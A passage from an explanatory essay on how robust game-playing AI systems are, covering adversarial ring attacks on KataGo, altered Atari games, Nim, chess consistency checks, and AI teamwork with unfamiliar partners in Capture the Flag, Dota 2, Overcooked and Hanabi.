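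For the third defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly, without passing it from neighbour to neighbour. If convolution caused the problem, this change should have removed it. They trained the new program from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top professionals. An adversary given further training won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits.

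| Program under attack | Attack | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 97% (4,096 visits) | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512 visits) | Drops sharply above 1,024 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65% (4,096 visits) | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096 visits) | 56% (65,536 visits) |
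| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary, ring | 59% (4,096 visits) | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary, ring | 81% (512 visits) | 4% (4,096 visits) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | not given | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The transformer result rules out convolution as a necessary cause. It does not rule out Wu's idea that networks learn an easy method of counting because rings are rare, since a transformer could do that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its habits and blind spots. They allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid the weakness. They also did not test the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onward, so their results do not show whether later versions have it.

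### Is KataGo still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that, after Pelrine's victories, Go programs could no longer be called superhuman. The post had at first called Go "unsolved", but its author changed the title after readers pointed out that a game is solved only when someone knows the result of perfect play, which nobody has ever known for Go. A harder question was whether Pelrine had really beaten KataGo himself, since a program had found the attack using a great deal of computing power.

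The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers too. Someone who beats a champion by playing a computer-found refutation of the champion's favourite opening has still won the game. This seems right, particularly since Pelrine had to work out how to build and surround a ring in each new position instead of reciting a list of moves. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

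The attack doesn't make KataGo any weaker against people who don't know about it, including nearly everyone who played it before 2022. If superhuman means reliably beating the best people under the conditions tested, KataGo is superhuman against unprepared opponents but not against those who have studied the attack, since even an amateur then wins.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that is much harder to meet than winning matches, which they call human robustness. A program meets it if a person of ordinary skill could never take over partway through a game and, without hindsight, reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested comes close, because almost any amateur who took over in time would save the ring. This standard is closer to what people tend to imagine when they hear that a machine plays better than any human.

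### Does KataGo understand connected groups?

Beginners learn about liberties in their first lesson, and once they understand the idea, they count a ring's liberties the same way as any other group's. The blogger had been "utterly certain" that strong Go programs would learn such basic concepts robustly. One commenter concluded that KataGo had instead learned an approximation of the concept, which almost always matches the real one in normal play but differs from it in rings.

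Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11 × 11 board in which Black is winning, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent. A player with the beginner's concept would have no reason to change their estimate so much.

The losses are also hard to blame on the test, since KataGo was playing Go under rules it had trained on, with far more search than it needs to beat professionals. If it had a general grasp of liberties, it would very rarely lose this way, so the losses are strong evidence that it lacks one.

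Wu points out that fights around rings vary enormously with the size of the ring, the space inside it, the state of the inner group and the liberties on each side. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, and professionals still misread some of them after a lifetime of study. KataGo handles the ordinary ones well because self-play supplies plenty of examples, but what it learns from them does not carry over to rings. So there may be no single missing idea that a few examples could supply. But this is also what one would expect if KataGo's skill consisted of many separate pieces of knowledge where a person would apply one rule.

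People might have similar blind spots. One commenter on the blog post imagined practising millions of times against a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to find his weaknesses. Nobody has searched for a person's weaknesses this thoroughly, so the comparison with KataGo is unequal. The post's author agreed that such a search would find flaws in Carlsen's play, but expected that only another top player could exploit them. No one can run the experiment, so either could be right.

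But a real Carlsen would also learn from his defeats. After losing the same way a few times, he would probably work out what was happening and avoid it in all its forms. The frozen copy of KataGo could not learn, which explains why it kept losing in the first experiment. When KataGo later trained on the attacks, it learned to deal with the rings it had seen but still lost to others that differed in ways a human player would hardly notice. Human-like blind spots would explain why KataGo had a flaw in the first place, but not why correcting it helped so little against similar attacks.

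KataGo loses less often when it searches more, which counts in its favour. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made the losing move at 1,600 visits and increased the search to 500,000 visits. It then preferred a winning move in eight of them. Search can make up for the network's error because it plays the moves out until the ring is gone from the board and can no longer be miscounted. Similarly, a person who had misjudged a position might discover the danger by working through the moves.

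The adversary partly adapted to this. In games against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to save the position came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo used less search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. KataGo compares possible futures, so it plans within Go. But its networks determine which futures the search explores and how it rates them, so even a huge amount of planning can fail to correct a large error in the networks.

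More ordinary training does not seem to fix this weakness either. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program by self-play, it became steadily stronger at normal Go but lost more often to the original ring attack.

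## Tests with changed rules, images and positions

Opponents exposed KataGo's trouble with rings by steering games towards positions that self-play rarely produces. Researchers can also change the game itself. They alter one feature of the task, such as the map, the colours or a rule, and measure how much of a trained program's skill remains. The altered task should be no harder for a person than the original. Otherwise the program may do worse simply because the task is harder.

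If a program's score drops when a game's rules, images or positions are changed, the program relied on something that had stayed the same throughout training. It may still have learned some general structure that it can no longer use. Similarly, a driver who gets home by turning left at a red barn may get lost when the barn is painted green, but still know every road beyond the turning. If the score does not drop, the program did not depend on the feature that changed, though it may depend on others.

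### Programs that coped with change

The clearest success is in Capture the Flag. Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated maps, and the agents easily beat people on maps that were new to both. Memorised routes cannot explain this, so the agents must have learned ways of finding the bases and carrying flags home that work on many maps of the same kind.

But the same procedure generated both the training and test maps. A map designed by a person might have features that this procedure never produces, and changing the rules would be a different kind of test. The result is therefore good evidence of generalisation within the range of the training, but much weaker evidence beyond it.

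Dota 2 changed while OpenAI Five was learning it. Its publisher, Valve, regularly releases new versions that alter the heroes, the items and the map, and OpenAI moved the program to a new version only eight days before it beat OG. This might look like adaptability, but the engineers did much of the adapting. Berner and colleagues modified the program more than twenty times in ten months, in operations they called "surgery". The aim in the simplest case was that, for every observation o,

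new policy(o) = old policy(o).

An engineer can connect a new input to the network with weights of zero, so that the input has no effect until training adjusts the weights. If the game itself had changed, the modified network's behavior could only approximately match the original's. After each modification, the program continued training in the new version.

Berner and colleagues roughly estimated that restarting OpenAI Five's training after every major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten, so its old skills did transfer, though only between versions of one game. After the match against OG, they trained a new network from scratch on the final version. It used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new network benefited from settings the researchers had worked out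 while training OpenAI Five. Still, training on many versions of Dota 2 had not made OpenAI Five better than a network trained only on the last one.

Berner and colleagues also varied the training games on purpose. Heroes started with slightly different amounts of gold, armour and speed, the program drew both teams at random, and it swapped, added or removed some of the items on its fixed shopping lists. They thought this variety was necessary to cope with human opponents, who try many different strategies. The one-against-one bot's loss to an unfamiliar purchase, the early magic wand, supports this view.

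Berner and colleagues reasoned that varying the items made OpenAI Five's play more robust, but they did not test this with a controlled comparison. Such comparisons can give surprising results, as one did for a rule meant to stop the heroes from crowding into one lane. The rule assigned each hero to random lanes and penalised it for leaving them. When the researchers later trained networks with and without the rule, it made little difference.

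OpenAI tested how the number of heroes used in training affects the speed of learning. It trained networks with pools of up to 80 heroes and tested them all in games that used only the five heroes of the smallest pool. Early training with 80 heroes was about 20 per cent slower than with 17, so learning many heroes at once seems to slow training surprisingly little, at least at first. The experiment did not test generalisation to unfamiliar heroes, because all the networks had practised with the heroes in the test. OpenAI's unfinished attempt to extend the program to 25 heroes is better evidence of that.

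### Easier versions of Atari games

Reinforcement learning programs have reached superhuman scores in all the standard Atari video games, but researchers usually train and test them on the same version of each game. Earlier studies had found that some programs did badly on harder versions, but this is difficult to interpret because people do worse on them too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly made the games easier instead. They overwrote parts of the game's memory while it ran, for instance to hold an object still or change its colour.

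The main comparison covered 15 games with one variant each. Programs trained on the original game for 200 million frames, more than a month of continuous play, and then played the variant without further training. About 130 people each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variant for another 15. The table gives typical scores on the original and the variant for people and for two of the programs, named after their learning algorithms.

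| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
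| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People did better on the variant in 13 of the 15 games, while the programs mostly did much worse. IMPALA held up best among the programs that learn from the screen image. Even so, after subtracting what random play would earn, it lost more than half of its score in ten games.

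In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good indicator of the ball's height, and earlier work had found that programs use it. When the opponent stood still, its paddle no longer indicated where the ball was, and PPO went from winning nearly every point to losing most of them, although the ball was still visible.

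In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road. When the traffic was stopped, crossing became trivial and people doubled their scores, but four of the six programs scored zero or close to it. In a second variant, where the cars stopped at the edge, PPO improved from 31 to 39, while IMPALA, which had done well in the first variant, fell from 33 to 11. Testing a program on only one altered version can therefore make it look much more or less robust than it is.

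The Breakout results show why a program whose score collapses may still have learned something general. In this game, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Turning all the bricks red did not lower PPO's score, but turning the paddle and ball red reduced it to almost nothing. PPO may still have learned where to move the paddle for a given path of the ball, but failed to detect the red ball. Results from a related program support this reading. It learned with the same algorithm but received only the outlines of objects, without their colours, and it scored 256 with the red paddle and ball, compared with 259 before the change. But the outlines did not help when the game's behaviour changed, and this program also scored zero in Freeway once the cars had stopped.

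In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her child and earns points for punching monkeys on the way. The programs had learned to go after the monkeys more than the child. Removing the monkeys cut their strategy's score from thousands of points to zero. This drop is therefore better evidence of what the programs had learned to aim for than of whether they could find their way to the child.

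The contrast with people is real, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variants partly because most programs did badly on them. In a wider set of about 30, some scores rose, and IMPALA's went up more than fivefold in the shooting game StarGunner when the flying enemies stood still. IMPALA's average score over the wider set was still above that of expert human players. The procedure also favored people, who always played the variant last, after more practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the programs' networks were frozen.

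Many of the human players were also beginners, with little skill for the changes to disrupt. In Boxing they lost the original game by about three points on average, worse than random play, and the recoloured one by about one. This improvement is hardly evidence of a robust skill. The large gains in games such as Frostbite are more convincing, because they suggest that people could see what had become easier and take advantage of it, which the programs mostly could not.

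### A simple game with a known winning rule

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player removes any number of counters from one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Unlike Go, Nim has a short rule that gives the winner and the right move in every position. The player writes the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and counts how many 1s there are in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the result is:

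| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against correct play. Here only the twos column is odd, so the player to move can win by making it even. The only move that does this and keeps the other columns even is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. Any move the opponent then makes will leave at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again, until the first player takes the last counter.

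In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. They distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. KataGo was a champion against unprepared opponents, but its mistakes with rings show that it was not an expert. In Nim, researchers can use the winning rule to check exactly how far a program is from being an expert.

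With five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the value network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90 per cent of the time. Adding a sixth heap of 11 reduced this to a little over 60 per cent. With a seventh heap of 13, the network did about as well as chance, and the program's choice of moves also became nearly random. The seven-heap program still improved for a while against its earlier versions, so its rising rating did not show that it was learning the rule that separates winning positions from losing ones.

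Even the five-heap program misjudged some positions. In the starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to a winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. Zhou and Riis then gave it the same position with two counters missing from the heap of 7. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9, but the policy network gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight. A search of more than four million simulations tried the winning move about nine times and did not correct the mistake, although the game has only 3,840 possible positions.

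The difficulty comes from parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. If there are a hundred heaps that each contain one counter or none, the player to move wins when the number of counters left is odd. Someone who can see only 99 of the heaps has no idea who is winning, whereas someone who can see most of a Go board usually has a fair idea. A neural network improves through many small adjustments that each make its predictions slightly better. But a network that takes account of only 99 heaps may predict no better than chance, so it has little to improve on gradually.

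Self-play adds another problem, because early in training both sides often lose from winning positions, which the program then learns to treat as lost. A network can learn an ordinary pattern despite some wrong labels, but earlier work by Zhou and Riis found that with parity, a modest share of wrong labels could reduce a network to guessing.

They ran two further experiments to test whether the network was the problem. In the first, they replaced it with a table that stored a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the table became about twice as accurate as the network at choosing moves, but no better at judging who was winning. This suggests that the training procedure can find good moves that the network has trouble representing. In the second experiment, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those, so the best strategy was always to take one counter.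 The network learned this within ten rounds of training. But this game is so much simpler than Nim that almost any learning program should master it, so the result is weaker evidence that parity in particular was the obstacle.

Zhou and Riis do not claim that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim, and they tested only a limited range of networks and settings. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes a later network by Riis that receives the previous position as well as the current one, and learns much better than a network that receives only the current position. If all the columns were even before the opponent moved, the columns that are now odd are exactly those that changed in the heap the opponent played on. The network can therefore use that one heap to work out which columns to make even again, instead of adding up all the heaps.

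The Nim study received wider attention in March 2026, after the journal *Machine Learning* published it. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* reported that AlphaGo's training method fails in the entire category of impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. But Zhou and Riis trained their program only on Nim, and it did fairly well on the smallest board. The difficulty may well be widespread, because a theorem shows that every position in an impartial game is equivalent to a Nim heap. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis concludes more cautiously that impressive performance does not prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

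People rarely work out the rule for Nim by themselves either. Their advantage is that they can learn it from a few minutes of explanation and then apply it to any number of heaps.

Similar mistakes occur in chess, but search usually corrects them. Zhou and Riis set up a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy network rated a losing pawn move above the correct move, but the search found the correct move almost immediately.

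### Equivalent chess positions

Nim's rule gives the right answer for every position, but no person plays chess well enough to correct a program like Leela. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, therefore compared Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value. If two such evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

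They made four comparisons. Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting a position should leave its value unchanged. Swapping the two sides' pieces along with the turn to move should also leave the value unchanged, as should playing the only legal move. Finally, the value should hardly change when Leela plays the move it ranks highest. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 amounts to 25 percentage points of the expected score.

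| Comparison | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Leela's preferred move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Serious contradictions were rare, as expected of a superhuman program, but some were bad enough to lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero because the move allowed checkmate.

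Rotating the board caused the most contradictions, perhaps because the test used positions without pawns. These seldom occur in master games, so Fluri and colleagues had to generate them artificially. The other comparisons used positions from real games, so the results do not separate the effect of rotation from that of unfamiliar positions. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

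Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), cites similar work on Stockfish, in which the contradictions in each position disappeared once the engine searched deeply enough. The consistency of these programs therefore seems to come partly from search and not only from their evaluation functions or networks.

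Passing such a test is weak evidence of understanding, because a program that rated every position a draw would get a perfect score. Failing is more informative, but how much it shows depends on why the program failed.

Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six language models, which are trained mainly on text and not specifically to play chess. The models read each position as a line of standard chess notation and estimated who was ahead. When the researchers rotated 500 positions without pawns, even the most consistent model gave matching evaluations for only 10.6 per cent of the pairs of original and rotated positions. They counted two evaluations as matching if they were within three pawns of each other, a generous margin roughly equal to the value of a knight.

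The same models were far more consistent when the researchers gave them a position once in notation and once in plain words, with consistent answers for between 54 and 97 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. In the rotation test, the models often refused to evaluate a position. In 1,324 of the 1,367 refusals for rotated positions, they wrongly called the position illegal, and in 818 of those they claimed that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king of each colour, so the models were misreading the notation.

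The models date from late 2025, and five of the six answered without working through the position first, so the figures are weak evidence of what newer models can do. They are also weaker evidence of chess ability than they seem, because a model that sees two kings where there is one has misread the board before judging who is winning.

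## Play alongside unfamiliar partners

Researchers can also change a program's teammates to test whether its cooperation extends to partners it has not trained with. Such cooperation is called ad hoc teamwork, and researchers usually test it by comparing the program's score alongside copies of itself with its score alongside strangers.

### Two doors

Suppose two agents must each choose one of two equally good doors without talking. They earn a point if they choose the same door and nothing if they don't. At first they choose at random. If they meet at the left door a little more often, training makes both of them more likely to go left, so going left earns the point even more often. Eventually they always go left and earn the point every time. Another pair might just as easily settle on the right door.

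Now take one agent from each of two separate training runs. Each is equally likely to have learned left or right, so

P(same door) = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½.

On average, these agents do no better with unfamiliar partners than if they had chosen at random, although each had a perfect record with its own partner. Testing only the original pairs would not have revealed this weakness.

When strangers play several rounds together, an agent that adjusts can score much higher than one with a fixed habit. Suppose it repeats its choice after a match and picks a door at random after a mismatch. If its partner always picks the same door, the chance of a mismatch is a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. Over ten rounds that adds up to about one mismatch, so the agent averages about nine points, while two strangers with fixed habits average five.

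Competitive games tend to hide such habits. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why with two simple games. In the first, a program plays against a person and picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points. The person replies badly, and the program gets 7. In the second, the two share a score. The program picks an option worth 8 points if the person plays correctly, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1. If a program has prepared for the best possible opponent, an opponent's mistakes can only help it, whereas a teammate's mistakes can ruin a plan that relies on the teammate playing well. Beating people is therefore weak evidence that a program can cooperate with them.

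### Mixed teams in Capture the Flag

The FTW agents were better prepared for unfamiliar partners than most programs because they had trained with varied partners. In the tournament with 40 people, Jaderberg and colleagues put people and agents on the same teams. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed pairs had a 5 per cent chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have not played with before. The agents had trained on two-a-side games but also coped with other team sizes.

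But the agent's individual skill could explain the 5 per cent. Jaderberg and colleagues rated the players with the Elo formula and treated a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings, which leaves out how well the members work together. If an agent's rating is D points above a person's, a mixed pair trails two agents by D, and a pair of people trails them by 2D. A 5 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a D of about 512, so two people would trail by about 1,023 points and win roughly one game in 360. Even without accounting for cooperation, then, the formula predicts that a person paired with an agent would occasionally beat two agents and that two people almost never would. A better test would rate the players from their other games and check whether mixed pairs do better or worse than the sum of their ratings predicts.

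Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) also report that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but they do not give the scores or the wording of the question. The rating measures a player's impression of a teammate, and a teammate who keeps bringing back flags probably makes a good impression even if they adjust little to others. The human players were also at a disadvantage as teammates because they were not allowed to talk. To separate helpfulness from skill, the researchers would have needed ratings of agents and people who played equally well.

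Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, denied that the agents were really collaborating. He said in Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* that they only respond to what happens in the game and don't exchange messages the way human players do. This standard seems too strict, since two people can carry a sofa downstairs without speaking, by watching each other.

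Jaderberg preferred not to define teamwork, but he pointed out in HotHardware's *DeepMind's Crazy Good AI Is Now Demolishing Human Players In Quake III* that an agent waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear is relying on its teammates. The agent does depend on them, but it may have learned only that waiting there usually works with the teammates it trained with. Pairing it with a teammate who never brings the flag back to their own base would show whether it stops waiting.

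### OpenAI Five with human teammates

OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as its four teammates. At the event where it beat OG, people played an exhibition game with copies of the program on their teams. OpenAI had considered such a match at The International the year before but assumed it would require special training, and was surprised at how well the program did without any. Testers said they felt supported, learned from the program and had fun.

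One of the players, the Dota 2 commentator Sheever, said that an AI teammate had sacrificed its hero for her. She imagined it thinking that she surely knew what she was doing, though she admitted she didn't. "But, you know, he believed in me," she said. Her story fits a program that trusts its partner and one that treats every teammate as a copy of itself equally well. Shared rewards had taught the copies to make sacrifices for each other, which makes sense if the teammate will use the sacrifice as a copy would. A program that had detected Sheever's uncertainty might have kept its hero alive.

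Raiman and colleagues add that the agents communicated aspects of their plans to their human teammates in the exhibition game. This may have helped the people adjust to the agents, but it doesn't show that the agents adjusted to them.

People then played 35,466 cooperative games during the Arena weekend, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. The totals in Engadget include a win rate only for the competitive games. A win rate alone would not have measured cooperation, because four excellent players can win despite a poor fifth. To measure it, OpenAI would have had to compare the same people's results against the same opponents with different teammates, such as OpenAI Five and equally skilled humans. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that in both video games, mixed teams may have done well because of the programs' individual ability rather than coordination with people.

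### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a test in which individual ability would count for less. It is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens are laid out so that the cooks get in each other's way or depend on each other. In one, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

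Some agents learned by self-play and others in populations of three. A third group learned to play with a model of a human cook, a network trained to imitate recordings of people playing together. Carroll and colleagues then paired every agent with a second human model, trained on different recordings.

The agents trained through self-play or in populations did very well with agents like themselves and far worse with the human model. Some drop was inevitable because the human model cooked less well than a trained agent. To account for this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the human model used for testing. It scored much higher with that model than the self-play agents did, so the model's weakness does not explain the whole drop. The agents trained with the first human model also did much better than the self-play agents.

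The results with real people were similar but weaker. Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agents trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Before the main analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, mainly because people weren't trying to cook and often just got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play agents fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06, compared with 0.01 without them). Removing them was reasonable, but they are also evidence of how the agents play with unfamiliar partners.

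Carroll and colleagues describe habits similar to those in the door example. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits, but the human model could not learn, which probably explains why the self-play agents did better with people. A mixed team's score therefore does not show which partner adjusted.

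Poor results with strangers in Overcooked can come from poor generalisation as well as from conflicting habits or an inability to cooperate. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes what happens when a person plays with Carroll and colleagues' agents in the simplest kitchen and leaves plates on several counters. The agents, including those trained with a human model, may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could still make soup. Like the Atari programs that could not cross an empty road, they fail in a situation that they did not meet in training. The partner created this situation, but the agents might fail in the same way if the plates had been there from the start.

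### Hints that only a partner understands

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that depends much more on interpreting a partner's actions. Players try to build five piles of cards in order, for at most 25 points. Each player sees the other players' cards but not their own. A player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a few tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Because hints are limited, good players infer more from them than their literal meaning. Programs trained together do this too, but they develop their own conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

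The table gives average scores for three programs trained by reinforcement learning. The test conditions varied, so only the large differences mean much.

| Program | With itself | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The three programs play equally well with themselves. The second also plays well with unfamiliar programs but badly with people, so success with unfamiliar programs is a poor guide to success with unfamiliar people. Pairs of people average 17 on one Hanabi website, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Other-Play scored close to that with human partners, at 15.8, but they were members of a board game club and may have differed in skill from the website's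 players.

Other-Play is a training method that discourages arbitrary habits. In Hanabi, it randomly relabels the card colours for one of the partners, so a private code based on "red" stops working. Suppose the two doors in the earlier example are worth 1 point each and a third is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the first two. If training keeps swapping those two doors for one of the agents, choosing either of them scores only 0.5 on average, so both agents learn to choose the third. Two agents trained this way in separate runs will also both choose the third door and score 0.9. But the method relies on the stranger having reasoned or trained in a similar way, and most human Hanabi players have not.

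Researchers had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better player. One person scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play. One participant complained that it had thrown away a card after being given information about it.

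*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) also found only a weak link between scores and opinions, in a larger experiment with 241 people. These results make the favourable ratings of the Capture the Flag agents harder to interpret. People seem to want to work with a partner whose actions they can understand and predict. But they felt that SmartBot understood them even though its rules were fixed, so a program can be rated highly even if it does little to adjust to the person.

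### Training for strangers

Another remedy is to vary the partners in training, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with their population of 30 agents, but the variety has to be of the right kind. Carroll and colleagues' populations did not solve the problem in Overcooked, although they had only three agents each. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most of their Hanabi agents learned to play well only with partners they had met in training, but that training with one particular rule-based partner led to much more general play.

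*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* describes a more systematic way to create variety, called Fictitious Co-Play. The method first trains many self-play agents from different random starting points, so that they develop different arbitrary habits. It also keeps earlier, weaker versions of each agent to imitate less skilled partners. A new agent then learns to play well with all of them. If its partners favour different doors, a fixed habit doesn't help, and the agent has to respond to what its partner does. In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher with new people than agents trained by self-play or with a human model did, and people strongly preferred it.

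Random starting points may still produce agents with similar habits, so *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to have different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method whose agent scored significantly higher than an expert human partner. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses an idea from the attacks on Go programs and searches for partners with whom the agent does badly. The agent would learn nothing about cooperating from a partner that refuses to cook, so the method searches only among partners that a model of plausible play can generate.

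An agent trained with many partners in one kitchen can still fail in a new kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) supports this. In 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen, methods that train in a single kitchen failed, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. An agent trained with varied kitchens and partners did better than one trained with varied kitchens alone. Earlier success with unfamiliar partners in a familiar kitchen had therefore shown a narrower ability than it seemed to.

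All of these agents learned their game by playing it or from recordings of play. An agent built on a language model would already have learned many human conventions from text, so it might fail less often with human partners, or fail in different ways.

### Partners who want something else

Even unfamiliar partners in these experiments normally share the program's goal of a high team score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes what can happen when they don't. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trains with partners of varying skill and habits, but all of them have learned to maximise the same score. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, they therefore make only onion soup, which is more efficient. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. A more helpful agent would adapt to the ingredient the person keeps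 choosing, even if that lowered the score.

The tomato example is still a mild case, because the agent has no preference of its own to give up. Suppose the left door gives one agent 2 points and the other 1, the right door does the reverse, and they get nothing if they choose differently. They have to settle who gives way. Taking turns would earn each of them 1.5 points a round on average, but each has a reason to hold out for the door that gives it more. If training rewards both agents with the team's total, as OpenAI Five's did by the end, each door is worth 3 points and the conflict disappears. Overcooked and Hanabi also give the team a single score. Success in these games can show that a program coordinates with a stranger, and sometimes that it adjusts to one, but the games never require it to compromise with a partner whose interests differ from its own.

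## Looking for plans inside the networks

Games with altered rules or unfamiliar partners show what a program does in a new situation, but researchers still have to infer how it chose. They can also examine the network while it plays. A network turns its input into a choice through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and any plan it makes must be among them. Examining the network matters most for OpenAI Five and FTW, which have no programmed search.

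### Reading activity and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen fact out of a network's activations. Researchers record the activations in many situations, note whether the fact was true in each, and fit a simple formula such as logistic regression:

P(fact is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are fitted weights. If the probe is accurate in situations it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the fact.

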